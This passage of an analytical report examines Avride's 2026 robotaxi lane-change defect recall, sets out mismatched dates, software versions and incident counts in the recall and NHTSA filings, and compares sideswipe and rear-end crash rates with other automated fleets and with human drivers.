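A later release, RC-07-14, warns the operator of a possible collision during a sideways move, which should help the operator recognise sooner that a lane change has gone wrong. In ordinary cars, blind-spot warnings, which also rely on a person to respond, were associated with only a modest drop in lane-change crashes. If Avride's warning uses the same detection and prediction as the planner, it will not warn of a collision that the planner has wrongly ruled out.

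### Dates and versions that don't match

The official documents disagree about which software was defective and when Avride fixed it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 January | Avride releases the first update, RC-01-05 |
| February | A robotaxi changing lanes hits the pickup in slow traffic |
| 26 March | Avride releases RC-03-26 |
| 27 April | RC-03-26 is on every affected vehicle |
| 6 May | NHTSA opens its investigation |
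| 26 June | NHTSA asks Avride for more information |
| 14 July | Avride releases the update with the collision warning |
| 7 August | Avride answers NHTSA |
| 13 August | Avride's safety team identifies the defect, and its safety board decides to report it |
| 19 August | Avride submits the recall report |

The recall report covers all software from before the 14 July release, but its remedy section treats the defect as fixed by 27 April. NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Vehicle Movement* (2026), describes the affected software as versions before RC-01-05, the January release.

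The difference affects how to explain the February crash, which happened after the January release. If the letter is right, that robotaxi either was still running old software or hit the pickup for some reason other than the defect. If the recall report is right, the January release was only part of the fix. The crash report doesn't show which is right, because it lists the software only as "v1.0", as do the reports on the other 15 crashes.

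The incident counts also differ. According to the recall report, NHTSA cited 21 incidents when it opened the investigation. The agency's opening document lists 18 report numbers, but three are versions of the report on the open-door crash, so it covers 16 crashes. Avride may have counted more incidents from the June request, but the documents don't explain the difference. The number of vehicles rose from an estimated 200 in May to 223 in August, perhaps because the fleet was growing.

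According to Avride's dates, it fixed the planner nine days before the investigation began and almost four months before the recall. Avride owns all the vehicles, so it did not have to notify customers or involve dealers. The recall mainly put the defect on the public record. The only update still to install was the collision warning, which had reached 60 percent of the fleet by 8 August and was due on every vehicle by the end of the month.

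Avride promised an amended report with the date it finished installing the warning, but no amended report appears to have been published by early December 2026. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a result of its investigation either. The Machine Record lists no step after the recall, and none of the ten investigations NHTSA opened most recently, between 23 October and 19 November, concerns Avride.

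One of those ten shows why a company's claim to have fixed a defect needs checking. In December 2025 Waymo filed a recall because its cars could drive past stopped school buses, and said it had updated the software on every affected vehicle by 17 November. NHTSA found that most of the reported incidents had happened after that date, and on 6 November 2026 it began examining whether the fix was adequate. Avride's two May crashes are a much smaller sample, and neither repeats the original fault, but NHTSA could make the same check on Avride by counting sideways conflicts per mile before and after each release.

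### Sideswipes by other robotaxis

Avride's record looks worse when compared with that of other companies. Espeland's data cover 1,437 crashes of automated light vehicles from July 2021 to June 2025. Of these, 303 were sideswipes or similar crashes between vehicles heading the same way, and the other vehicle struck the automated car in 94 percent of them. The automated car struck the other vehicle with its system still driving at impact nine times in those four years, while Avride's robotaxis did so three times in three months.

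The pattern is similar for rear-end crashes. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) counts 446 of them in the same data. The automated car ran into the vehicle ahead in 12, and its system was still driving in six of those. Avride had three such crashes in December and January. Both presentations were by NHTSA staff, one of whom states that the figures are not safety claims. The counts are not adjusted for mileage, but the other fleets drove far more than Avride could have, since Waymo alone had covered about 50 million driverless miles by IIHS's count.

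The first section's IIHS comparison of Waymo with human drivers combines every kind of crash, so it does not show how much of Waymo's advantage came from lane changes.

In Espeland's counts, cars without a safety driver, most of them Waymo's, were in 242 of the same-direction sideswipes and were the striking vehicle in eight. Over 50 million miles, that is roughly one crash as the striking vehicle per 6 million miles. In 1999 human drivers had one police-reported crash involving an intentional lane change per 13 million miles, or about one per 4.5 million including estimated unreported crashes. The robotaxi rate falls between the two, so it doesn't show whether Waymo's cars are better or worse than people at changing lanes.

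This estimate could be too high or too low. Companies have to report minor contacts that two human drivers would often settle between themselves, which makes the robotaxis look worse. Waymo's mileage and Espeland's crashes may not cover exactly the same period. Robotaxis drive mostly on city streets, while the human figure includes quiet rural interstates. The car that strikes the other in a sideswipe is not always the one changing lanes. About 3 percent of the driverless cars in these crashes were changing lanes when another vehicle struck them, which adds around seven crashes to the eight.

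The sideswipe category is a poor fit for lane-change crashes. In 24 percent of the driverless sideswipes, the robotaxi was picking up a passenger. Espeland quotes reports in which a passenger opened a door into the path of a passing car, which few people would count as a lane-change crash. A comparison of sideswipe rates would have to exclude these cases to show how well a planner changes lanes.

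In another 43 percent the robotaxi had stopped, and in 10 percent it was parked. A stationary car can't sideswipe anyone, so an analysis of which vehicle struck the other favours the robotaxi in these crashes. But some of those cars had probably stopped where other drivers had to steer around them, and Espeland's categories don't separate a robotaxi queuing at a red light from one blocking a lane.
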